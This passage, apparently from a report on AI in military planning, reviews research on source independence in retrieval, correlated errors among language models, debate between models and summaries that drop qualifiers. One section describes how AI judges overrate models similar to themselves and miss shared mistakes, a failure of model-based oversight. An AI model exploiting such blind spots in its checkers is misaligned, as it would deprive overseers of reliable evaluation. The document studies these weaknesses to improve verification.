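Zhao and colleagues built a test of whether language models can make such judgements. A judge model reads a question, the retrieved documents and a cited answer, then works through up to six steps. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether more than one source supports it, and whether those sources have at least two roots. It then checks whether the answer recognised any conflict, represented the sources fairly, and gave more weight to the better ones where they disagreed. The score records the first step the answer fails. The researchers rewrote answers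 and added documents to create 1,160 cases, which other models and human experts checked.

Without special training, open models gave exactly the right score in 22 to 87 per cent of cases. Longer reasoning did not always help. One model's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower at high effort than at medium, although it wrote about six times as much. A small model that the researchers trained for the task reached 84 per cent, close to the best result, at a much lower cost.

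These percentages cover the whole sequence of steps. On the independence step alone, Zhao and colleagues' trained models scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on a measure that combines missed copies and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues give no separate figure for models without this training, so the results do not show how well an off-the-shelf model would recognise copies. The trained models also learned from examples built the same way as the test, and real documents in a military store may be harder to judge.

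The researchers then used their small judge model to train another model to write better-supported answers. The share of answers that passed the independence step rose from 31 to 62 per cent. The share that failed at that step, because their several citations traced back to one root, also rose, from 24 to 34 per cent. Many answers that had previously contained no valid citation now cited copies. The model could not search again during this training, so it could not honestly cite a second root when all the documents retrieved on a claim shared one.

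A judge model also depends on clues in the text, such as matching sentences, a named news agency or identical figures, so it would probably have had as much trouble with the CIA's reports on Iraq as the analysts did. Identical figures can also mislead it, because two engineers who measure the bridge correctly will both write seventeen tonnes without copying each other.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

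*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to detect copying from shared errors. If two sources give the same false value, one has probably copied the other or both have copied a third, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Agreement on a true value is weaker evidence of copying, since both sources may just be right. Mapmakers have long used the same idea by adding invented streets to their maps, since a rival's map that shows one is almost certainly a copy.

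Suppose two databases list weight limits for many bridges. Each gives the wrong limit for about 20 per cent of the bridges, and each bridge has ten possible false values, all equally likely. If the databases are independent, the probability that both are right about a given bridge is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that both give the same false value is 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.004.

Now suppose that one database copies the other for 80 per cent of the bridges and works independently for the rest. The probability that both have the true value is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, and the probability that they share a false value is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161.

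| Entries for one bridge | If independent | If one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Suppose the staff has measured ten of these bridges and initially puts the chance of copying at 10 per cent. The databases agree on the true value for seven bridges and on the same false value for two, and they differ on one. Multiplying the ratios gives about 1,160, which raises the probability of copying to 99 per cent. If the databases had agreed on the true value for all ten bridges, they would have agreed more often, but the probability would have risen only to 41 per cent.

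The staff can then discount the copies. Suppose five databases list the capacity of a bridge that nobody has measured. Three give seventy tonnes and two give seventeen, but two of the three appear to copy the third. If each copying database counts as a fifth of a vote, because only a fifth of its entries are independent, seventy gets 1.4 votes and seventeen gets 2.

This method can find copies that text matching misses, because a rewritten document may still contain the original's wrong numbers. It works less well when some mistakes are much more common than others. If clerks often hear "seventeen" as "seventy", and this accounts for half of all errors on this bridge, the ratio for that shared mistake falls from 40 to about 8. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is military, has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is about 4. The staff would need to find several shared mistakes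 before it could be confident that one database had copied another.

Detecting copies also requires knowing which values are false. Dong and colleagues' method can begin with a vote, estimate who copies whom, discount the copies and vote again, repeating these steps until the results settle. If most of the databases contain the same false entry, the first vote will treat it as true and the agreement won't look like copying. Measuring even a few bridges gives the method a much better starting point.

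### Weighting sources by reliability

Another approach gives more weight to sources that are usually right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) developed an early version, RA-RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. It keeps each source's documents separate, so a source that publishes a thousand pages still has only one vote. The language model answers the question once for each source, and software discards answers that the documents do not support. It then groups answers with the same meaning and adds up the votes.

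RA-RAG sets the weights by first treating all sources as equally reliable. It queries each source with a set of questions, provisionally treats the majority answer to each question as true, and gives more weight to sources that agree with the majority. It then repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stop changing, so nobody has to check the facts by hand.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources on Natural Questions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions. Good sources gave correct information 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent.

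| Method, using Llama 2 | Accuracy with one bad source | Accuracy with seven bad sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 0.560 | 0.168 |
| Equal votes | 0.744 | 0.312 |
| RA-RAG | 0.738 | 0.552 |
| No retrieval | 0.238 | 0.238 |

When seven of the nine sources were usually wrong, standard retrieval did worse than no retrieval. RA-RAG almost matched a version given each source's true reliability, which scored 0.555. The algorithm could identify the good sources because the bad ones contradicted one another. Each bad source picked its false answer at random from nine possibilities. If every source answered every question, two good sources would agree about 81 per cent of the time and two bad ones only about 10 per cent.

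Copying would remove this advantage. Suppose six of the seven bad sources copy the seventh, and every source answers every question. Their seven identical votes win the first round every time, so the algorithm gives them a perfect reliability of 1. The two good sources agree with the winning answer only about 10 per cent of the time. RA-RAG's formula multiplies reliability by the number of sources and subtracts 1, so each bad source gets a weight of 8 and each good source a weight of −0.1. Further rounds do not correct this. Hwang and colleagues did not test this case, because they generated all their sources independently.

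Weighting sources by accuracy would not solve the problem either. Suppose seven outlets copy a news agency that is right 90 per cent of the time, while two others are just as accurate but report independently. All nine would get the same weight, so the seven would outvote the two whenever they disagreed. On yes-or-no questions, the vote would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as the agency alone. If the staff first merged the seven into one source, the three remaining votes would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. Software should therefore look for copies before it weights sources.

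In a test on real sources, Hwang and colleagues used Google News articles to check statements by two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The reliability estimates were fairly close to those from human fact-checking. For the X account, the method estimated 0.66 and human fact-checking gave 0.74. But many of the articles may have relied on the same fact-check, and the researchers did not trace where the articles got their information. They also warn that the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects with few sources to compare. Much of what a military staff wants to know is of this kind.

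### Sourcing standards and provenance records

US intelligence agencies have had rules on sourcing since the years after the Iraq estimate. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, based on factors such as the age of the information, the source's access to it and any possible bias. Analysts must also distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206 requires finished analysis to cite its sources and provides for a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

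An answer could meet the requirement to cite sources even if its five accurate citations all lead to copies of the same original. The summary statement is the natural place to tell readers this, but the analyst can do so only if someone has discovered the shared origin. The directives apply to analysis by intelligence agencies, so they may not cover an AI answer that a planning staff uses but that never becomes a finished intelligence product.

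It is unclear how far language models can meet these standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence staff raises the research question of how to verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources, but does not offer a test.

Provenance records, which show where information came from and how people or software changed it on the way, could make tracing easier. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists ways to check a document, including its metadata, digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single comma changes the hash, so hashes find exact copies and miss rewritten ones. A digital signature can show who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it is true, so signatures would not have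 exposed Curveball's reports as false.

The most useful record for finding copies would be an identifier for the evidence root that stays attached when someone summarises, translates or forwards a report. An agency could give each human source an arbitrary number, so that readers could see that a hundred reports came from one person without learning who it was. Sharing these numbers between countries would be difficult, because an ally may not want to reveal even that two of its reports share a source. Software would also have to attach the numbers to a language model's answers, since the model may leave them out when it summarises.

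### What a curated collection leaves out

A staff could avoid much of the open web's duplication by letting its model search only documents that editors have approved. Einarsson and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this restriction in a service that answers questions about the European Union in Icelandic. Before Iceland's referendum in August 2026, they had the system answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles by experts and once from the open web. Five social science students then assessed many of the answers.

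| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one source flagged by a reviewer | 6% | 35% |
| Evaluations that found the answer accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |

Reviewers could flag curated articles only as out of date and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the flags are not directly comparable. The difference in accuracy on answered questions was not statistically significant. The main drawback of the curated collection was therefore that it often had no answer. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, while many of the questions concerned the debate in 2026.

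When the researchers listed trusted sites in the model's instructions, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12 to 21 per cent. Reviewers rated answers with flagged sources about as highly as other web answers for readability and relevance, so readers could not rely on the quality of the writing to judge the sources. A staff that wants to exclude a source should therefore have the search software block it instead of asking the model to avoid it.

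A curated collection can still contain copies, and editors who share a belief may approve documents that reflect it. The military's target database was also curated, but its entry for the school in Minab was about ten years out of date.

Filtering retrieved pages also removes evidence. Zhou and Qian rated 200 web pages on how far their publishers had an undisclosed interest in the subject. Removing the pages with high ratings would have left about 62 per cent of the evidence, with pages near the top of the search results given more weight. The figure is rough because only one person rated each page. Some of the removed pages may also have contained accurate information that appeared nowhere else. Labelling pages with the publisher's interest, instead of removing them, would have preserved that information.

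The Icelandic system usually reported when its curated collection had too little material. This is a drawback for a public website, but it could help a planning staff. An officer who learns that the approved documents do not give the bridge's strength can record an assumption and send an engineer to measure it. If the software instead searches the open web and finds five copies of a ministry's press release, the officer may see no reason to send anyone.

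## Why different models make the same mistakes

An officer who doubts one model's answer can ask another company's model the same question. This helps less if the two models often make the same mistakes. Software engineers were already asking in the 1980s how often two ordinary programs make the same mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programmers who work apart will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss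 the project with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. At these failure rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight versions failed at once.

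Reading the code showed why. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a single teacher probably did not cause them. Nobody had copied anything, and the only common source of evidence an analyst would have found was the specification, which was not at fault.

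Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, went further and argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence for life-critical software. Interest in the method has returned because language models have made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes than when 27 students wrote them.

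### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared mistakes using results from two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, HELM. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

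| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both share a base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and more than 13 points higher on HELM. A staff that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

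Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options and one of them accounts for three-quarters of all mistakes. When two independent models both err, they will pick the same wrong answer about 59 per cent of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. Agreement above chance therefore does not by itself show that the models depend on one another.

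### Judges that share the mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more careful measure of similarity, which they call CAPA. It has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Two models that are each right 70 per cent of the time on four-option questions would, by chance, both be right 49 per cent of the time and pick the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time, so their chance agreement is 52 per cent. If they agree on 76 per cent of questions, their similarity is (76 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. The measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability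 each model gives to each option, so two nearly undecided models that lean slightly towards different options are not treated as opposites.

Companies and researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a military staff might do the same with summaries or draft plans. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was because the similar models were often more accurate, but the effect remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the same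 questions and the small Qwen model only 41.

Shared errors can inflate a model's score without favouritism. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a second model makes the same 20 mistakes and 10 more. The judge will mark the 20 shared mistakes as correct and give the model 90 per cent when it deserves 70. On both leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. A staff that has one model check another's summaries will mostly catch the mistakes that the checker would not have made.

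Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Both studies used Hugging Face's leaderboard, so their evidence partly overlaps. Kim and colleagues also found the pattern on HELM and in a separate test with job applications, which strengthens the result.

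### Three forecasters and one outcome

Planners ask for forecasts more often than for answers to exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Using the average of 0.77, the formula for the effective number of sources makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources. Spiro concludes that they are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

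The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50 per cent are both 0.5 too high when the event doesn't happen and 0.5 too low when it does, so their errors correlate perfectly. Yet if the events are coin tosses, 50 per cent is the best possible forecast and neither forecaster is biased.

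The problem also affects forecasters with some skill. Suppose that half of all events happen. Two forecasters give an average of 63 per cent to the events that happen and 37 per cent to those that do not, and their forecasts also vary randomly and independently by about 20 percentage points. Their mean squared error is 0.18, about the same as GPT-4o's and Gemini's. The correlation of their errors is 0.77, the same as Spiro's average, even though the two forecasts are independent once the outcome is known. If the random variation were 30 points and the mean squared error were unchanged, the correlation would be about 0.5. How much of Spiro's 0.77 comes from shared bias therefore depends on how widely the models' forecasts varied.

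The correlation of 0.77 does show that averaging the three models would gain little, because averaging cannot remove uncertainty about the event itself. To find out whether the models share a bias, one would have to correlate their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if that research used similar questions and the same measure. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

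Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's combined human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro controlled for this, the models had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that people resisted the bias, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, with a mean squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of the three models, so a tired staff officer might be easier to influence.

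The models may have learned their biases from what people had written. Spiro infers this from a comparison with forecasts on Metaculus. The topics on which Metaculus users overestimated the chance of an event before ChatGPT's release were largely the same ones on which the models did (a correlation of 0.87). The resemblance disappeared after the release, but there were only five topics, so the change could be due to chance. If Spiro is right, an officer's common sense may be a less independent check on a model's forecast than it seems.

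### Hard questions or shared beliefs

Exam questions present a similar difficulty, because even independent models tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose two models each get 95 per cent of easy questions right and 45 per cent of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both, so each model's accuracy is 70 per cent. A baseline calculated from this figure alone predicts that both models will be right or both wrong on 58 per cent of questions. They will match on about 70 per cent, even though neither influences the other and they share no special weakness.

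In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The reanalysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Applying it to each answer option separately also let the researchers account for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

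This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. In the river example, suppose that a ministry's false figure of seventy tonnes appears throughout every model's training data, as state media can dominate the web pages in a small language. All the models will get the bridge's strength wrong. Item response theory will then classify the question as hard and attribute the shared error entirely to its difficulty, even though the question is easy for anyone who has read the engineer's report.

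A group of very similar models can look independent if they are compared only with each other. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the new models correctly answered some of the questions that had seemed hard. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement count as normal, because they cannot determine this from the data.

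Knight and Leveson's calculation is open to the same objection because it assumes that each program is equally likely to fail on every case. They suggested that some parts of the problem might just be harder. But they could inspect the programs, and they found the same misunderstanding of cosines in four of them. In that case, the shared misconception made that part of the problem hard.

The objection does least to weaken the finding that models of similar origin make similar mistakes. In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that matched the models' contributors, families and development methods better than any speciality, such as mathematics. Kim and colleagues' results on company and architecture also support this finding. All the pairs in their comparison answered the same questions, so difficulty alone would not easily explain why pairs from the same company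 agreed more. For HELM, which contains fewer kinds of models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or so alike that the method could not detect their similarity.

The claim that better models make more similar mistakes is less secure. Two very accurate models may make similar mistakes because both fail mostly on the hardest questions. Goel and colleagues rejected this explanation because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But their baseline is one of those whose results changed substantially when Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty.

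If two models often give the same wrong answer, their agreement gives an officer only weak evidence that an answer is correct, whether the question was hard or the models had learned the same falsehood. The remedy depends on the cause. A staff can reduce errors that come from a shared base model by buying a system built on a different one. If the question is hard for every language model, the staff needs another kind of source, such as an engineer who measures a bridge.

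### Training models to fail separately

A developer could also try to train several models so that they do not all fail on the same case. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out mathematically when this is possible for models that answer yes-or-no questions. They calculated the chance that every model in a group gets a particular case wrong. This is useful to a staff that investigates disagreements, because if even one model is right when the others are wrong, there will be a disagreement to investigate.

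Models trained on the same data can fail together because the data lack a relevant example. Suppose one military vehicle in a thousand is of a rare type, and an image classifier can learn to recognise that type only by seeing an example. A training set of 1,000 pictures has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains none, a hundred classifiers trained on it may all miss the vehicle. With 5,000 pictures, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid the need for more data in cases like this. Developers must add roughly the same amount of independent data each time they want to make joint failure ten times less likely.

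Other failures come from chance in the training process itself, such as the random numbers with which a model starts. Repeating the training on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods that are "replicable", meaning that if the random numbers stay the same, the model will almost always give the same answer on a case whichever sample it was trained on. Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, and ρ the chance that a change of sample changes its answer. For most samples, the chance that k models trained with different random numbers all fail is at most

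(2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 5 per cent and ρ at 1 per cent, the limit for three models is 0.2 cubed, or 0.8 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples. But replicable training needs a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers who do not need replicability for other reasons split the data and train each model on a separate part. Each model will usually be somewhat less accurate, but the models will be less likely to fail together.

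Modern systems are rarely built from scratch. Several tools may be adaptations of one large base model, and Cohen and colleagues show that this can raise the chance that they fail together. For example, suppose that one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes every tool built on it miss a certain kind of decoy, while tools built on the others always recognise it. If three tools share a base model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three will miss the decoy. If each has its own independently trained base model, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

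These theorems are about idealised classifiers and independent samples. Companies train language models on largely the same web pages, so the separate base models in the example are more independent than any a staff can buy. Asking one language model the same question several times is a poor substitute for retraining. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared book reviews written by models with human reviews of the same books. The average human rating of a book ranged from very negative to very positive, while one model's reviews were overwhelmingly positive. Making the model choose its words more randomly, or write as a particular person, did not restore the range of opinion. A staff that asks its usual model to play the enemy commander may likewise get much the same view of the battle in different words.

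### When models debate

A staff could have several models read and debate one another's answers before settling on one, instead of counting votes. The hope is that a model with the right answer will bring the others around to it, which requires at least one model to have it. *ReConcile* (2023) gives an example in which several copies of ChatGPT start with the same wrong answer and keep it through the whole debate, because the debate gives none of them a reason to change it.

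Debate can also remove a disagreement that would have warned the user. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested debates among copies of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. After three rounds, the majority answer was only modestly more accurate, but the models were unanimously wrong more often than models that had only reflected on their answers. On questions where the debating models disagreed at first, the effective number of independent voters fell over twelve rounds of debate.

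Suppose two of three models predict that a bridge can carry tanks and the third predicts that it cannot. An officer who sees this split has a reason to send an engineer. If the models then debate and the third changes its answer, the officer sees three models in agreement and may not send anyone, even though the debate added no new information about the bridge. The officer would be safer with a record of the answers the models gave before they saw one another's.

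*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) explains the effect with a mathematical model of debate. Each LLM treats earlier answers as evidence about which idea lies behind the question, so an idea that several answers repeat quickly gains weight. This can strengthen the correct answer if the answers came from different knowledge, but if they came from the same misconception, the LLMs count it again in every round, as the sensor nodes did with the report of a tank battalion that they sent each other.

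Evidence that debate improves accuracy is mixed. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites early work in which debate improved factual accuracy and reasoning. It also cites a later study by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference between debate and independent answers when both used the same method to combine answers. Some of the benefit attributed to debate may therefore have come from the final vote. Wu and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, found that weak models corrected only 3.6 per cent of biased positions during debate.

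Mixing different models seems to make shared errors less likely. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that a small bias in each model, combined with a tendency to conform, can lock a group into a biased answer. This happened less often in groups of different models. The researchers tested only two artificial and two realistic tasks, using simplified debates where each model took one of two positions.

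Choosing a course of action is harder to test than any of these tasks because it usually has no single correct answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that open-ended questions have no reference answer for the models to converge on, so any agreement must come from the exchange itself. If three models end a debate in favour of crossing upstream, they may agree only because one of them argued for it most confidently.

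### One vendor or several

An armed force that uses one vendor's model throughout will have the same weaknesses in every headquarters. If a brigade asks the model where the enemy's guns are, and the division above it uses the same model to check the brigade's plan, the division's agreement adds little assurance that the plan is sound. An update from the vendor could also introduce a new error everywhere on the same day, and an enemy who found one way to deceive the model could use it along the whole front.

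Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this is not an error rate. But the software at separate headquarters could likewise all rank a report of enemy movement as unimportant, so that no one sees it, even if the headquarters use different models.

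Using a single vendor does have advantages. The force has one system to secure and one set of weaknesses to learn, and it can spend all its testing effort on that system. Officers who know that every answer comes from the same model may also be less likely to treat repeated answers as confirmation. The risk that they will do so is greater when the model is hidden inside several products with different names.

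Buying models from several vendors only partly reduces the chance that they make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, an average pair of models from different companies and with different architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply a figure of about 54 per cent for an otherwise similar pair with the same company and architecture, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Different company names also do not guarantee different models. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

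A second model can still be worth having. Suppose two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. They are both wrong on 50 questions, and give the same wrong answer on 30 of those. They agree on 880 questions and are wrong on 30 of them, or 3.4 per cent. This is much better than the 10 per cent error rate of one model, but about eight times worse than the 0.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent and each question had three wrong options. The models disagree on the other 120 questions, which include 70 of the first model's 100 mistakes. An officer who investigates every disagreement will have a chance to find those 70, but will miss the 30 shared mistakes because both models gave the same answer.

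Models might make the same mistakes more or less often in military planning, since these studies used exam questions, job applications and public forecasts. A force choosing a second model should look for one with a different base model and different training data, and accept a slightly lower score if fewer of its mistakes overlap with the first model's.

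## How an AI output becomes a planning assumption

A summary can turn an uncertain estimate into a plain number just by leaving out a qualifier such as "probably" or "if the crane works". A second model is then of little use as a check, because any model that reads the summary will probably repeat the number.

### From an attaché's report to a logistics table

In an invented example, a division is to land through a foreign port and advance inland. An attaché, an officer at an embassy, visits the port and reports how much it can unload. A language model summarises his report, planners draft a course of action from the summary, and a supply officer copies the figure into a table.

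| Document | What it contains about the port | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attaché's report | "Could probably unload up to 3,000 tonnes a day if both cranes work. One was idle." | |
| Summary | "The port can unload up to 3,000 tonnes a day." | The doubt, the condition and the idle crane |
| Course of action | "The division will land through the port, which unloads 3,000 tonnes a day." | "Up to" |
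| Logistics table | 3,000 | Where the figure came from |

The summary is the most harmful step because it omits both the uncertainty and the condition. It keeps "up to", so the sentence still looks cautious. The supply officer could not have recorded the condition even if he had known it, because his table has a column for tonnes but none for conditions.

The division uses 2,400 tonnes a day, and planners who work from the table expect a daily surplus of 600 tonnes. At that rate, building the 6,000-tonne reserve they want before the advance takes ten days, so they set the attack for the eleventh day. If the second crane is broken, the port unloads only about 1,500 tonnes a day, and the division will be about 900 tonnes short every day and never build a reserve.

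Other planners then base their own decisions on the figure. A neighbouring division times its attack to match, and the navy sends its only crane ship elsewhere because the port does not seem to need it. These decision-makers have never seen the attaché's report. An officer who corrected the table a week later would have to find every decision based on the old figure.

The table should give both capacity figures and the condition that determines which one applies, because an average would hide the possible shortage. If there is a 60 per cent chance that both cranes work, the average capacity is 2,400 tonnes, exactly what the division uses. The table would then show no shortage, despite a 40 per cent chance of a serious one.

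The attack depends on the second crane, and nobody knows whether it works, so under doctrine the staff should list it as an assumption and try to check it. But people list what they recognise as uncertain, and this figure looked like a fact when it reached them. The war game won't test the figure either if the officers play out the enemy's moves but take their own supplies from the table. If an officer asks the headquarters' AI assistant to confirm the figure, the search software may return the summary, the plan and the table as three sources for it.

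People turned uncertain advice into firm plans long before they had software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus' story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire.

Language models may lose qualifiers more often than people do, at least when summarising scientific papers. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. An attaché's report is shorter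 and plainer than a scientific paper, so the rate of overgeneralisation could be quite different for military reports.

The problem is easy to miss in an informal trial. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft Copilot summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it performed well and preserved the essential points when they changed the length and format. But a reader who checks only for essential points would probably accept the summary of the attaché's report too, because it has the right port and number.

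AI may also reduce the number of people who could remember the idle crane. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) cites Georgetown University research on the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where AI allowed 20 people to do fire-support work that had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. With a smaller staff, fewer people read the original reports.

### The centre of gravity as a built-in assumption

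Doctrine can shape an answer before the staff has any data about the enemy. Many Western staffs begin by looking for the enemy's centre of gravity, the main source of its power to fight. They work out what the centre of gravity can do, what it needs for that and which of those needs are vulnerable, and they plan to strike the vulnerable ones.

The centre-of-gravity model is only one way to think about a campaign. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026) contrasts it with a German tradition in which the commander creates the decisive point through judgement as the battle develops. Soviet planners sought to put sustained pressure on the enemy's whole system, and Chinese doctrine also aims to disrupt the system instead of one decisive part. A staff that applies the centre-of-gravity model to an enemy that fights on different principles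 may pick targets that matter little to that enemy.

A prompt for the enemy's centre of gravity presupposes that there is one. Almost any model will give an answer. Five models may even give the same answer, but their agreement is not evidence that the concept fits, because the staff did not ask them whether it does.

The frame can also determine which facts matter. Suppose the staff planning the landing asks for the enemy's centre of gravity, and the model names an armoured division. Defeating the division takes a heavy force, which needs the port. If the staff had asked what allows the enemy to keep fighting, the model might have named fuel from a neighbouring country. A small force might have been able to cut off the fuel without using the port, in which case the broken crane would not have mattered.

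Sookermany and Slensvik have seen the effect of such frames in their teaching. Student teams that followed the standard procedure often converged quickly on similar centres of gravity and courses of action. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on the problem itself reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. The two officers give no numbers, and the different conclusions were not necessarily better.

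They blame the standard procedure for this convergence, so it can evidently happen without AI. They expect AI to strengthen it because pattern recognition and network mapping suit centre-of-gravity analysis much better than they suit a commander's judgement during a battle. This is plausible, but they have not measured the effect.

### Several consistent plans at US Forces Japan

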